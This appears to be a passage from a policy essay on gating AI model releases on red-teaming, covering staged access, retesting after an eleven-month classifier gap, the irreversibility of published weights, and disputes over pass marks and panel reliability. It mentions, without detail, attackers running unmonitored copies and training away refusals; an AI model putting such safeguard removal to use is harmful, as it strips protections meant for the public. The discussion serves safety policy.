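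A developer can release a model in stages and set a different red-teaming requirement for each. It might give access to vetted laboratories after a short test, to paying customers after a longer one, and to the general public only after specialists have tried for several hundred hours and failed to find a serious flaw. If the first test missed a flaw, the model would then reach a few hundred identifiable people instead of millions of strangers.

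Testing has to continue after launch because safeguards can fail without anyone attacking them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". A red-team exercise finished before the gap opened could not have found it, and whatever checks Anthropic ran afterwards took most of a year to do so. This is a good argument for requiring regular retests as a condition of keeping a model on sale.

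A release rule also cannot prevent harm that a model does before launch, as in the attack on Hugging Face. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing risk for this reason.

### Why published weights are different

Staged release and later repair both depend on the developer's control of the model. When customers use a model on the developer's computers, the developer can replace a classifier overnight, ban an account or switch the model off. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can still release a safer version, but attackers can keep running the old one on their own machines, without classifiers or monitoring, and train away any remaining refusals.

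Releasing the weights in stages does not help much either, because a single leak makes them permanently public. If a developer sends the weights to 50 vetted organisations, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking them within a year, the chance that at least one will is about 64 per cent.

Red-teaming a model's refusals is of little use in deciding whether to publish its weights, because that decision depends on what the model can do with no safeguards at all. The case for flexible judgement is also weakest here, because after publishing the weights, leaders can no longer act on new evidence as they could with a hosted model.

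### Where the two sides really disagree

Many people on both sides would accept a pass mark that applied to every developer. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave these decisions to the companies. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers giving government the power to block inadequately safeguarded models over limiting computing power, because that approach rewards companies for building safer technology. This extends to a whole industry the argument that a gate motivates staff. The two sides disagree about how one company should behave until such a law exists.

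They differ on whether leaders will hold back a profitable model when no rule requires it. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos and its November pause suggest that leaders sometimes will. But both decisions came from a company that had recently had a strict policy and wanted a reputation for caution. A better test would be a serious finding just before a launch that investors were counting on, and Anthropic, now a listed company, may face one soon.

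They also differ on how much a delay sets a developer back. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within two, and both companies remained among the leaders. These cases favour making release conditional on red-teaming when developers can fix the problems it finds within a few months, but they don't show that a company could wait a year.

The reliability of the verdict is also disputed, and there is hardly any evidence on whether two equally qualified panels, attacking the same product for the same number of hours, would agree on whether it passed. If they agreed nine times out of ten, a fixed rule would be reasonable. If they agreed only slightly more often than chance, the rule would make release largely a matter of chance, and the finding would also be poor evidence for anyone deciding by judgement. A developer could test this by hiring a second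 panel, but none of the published exercises described above did so.
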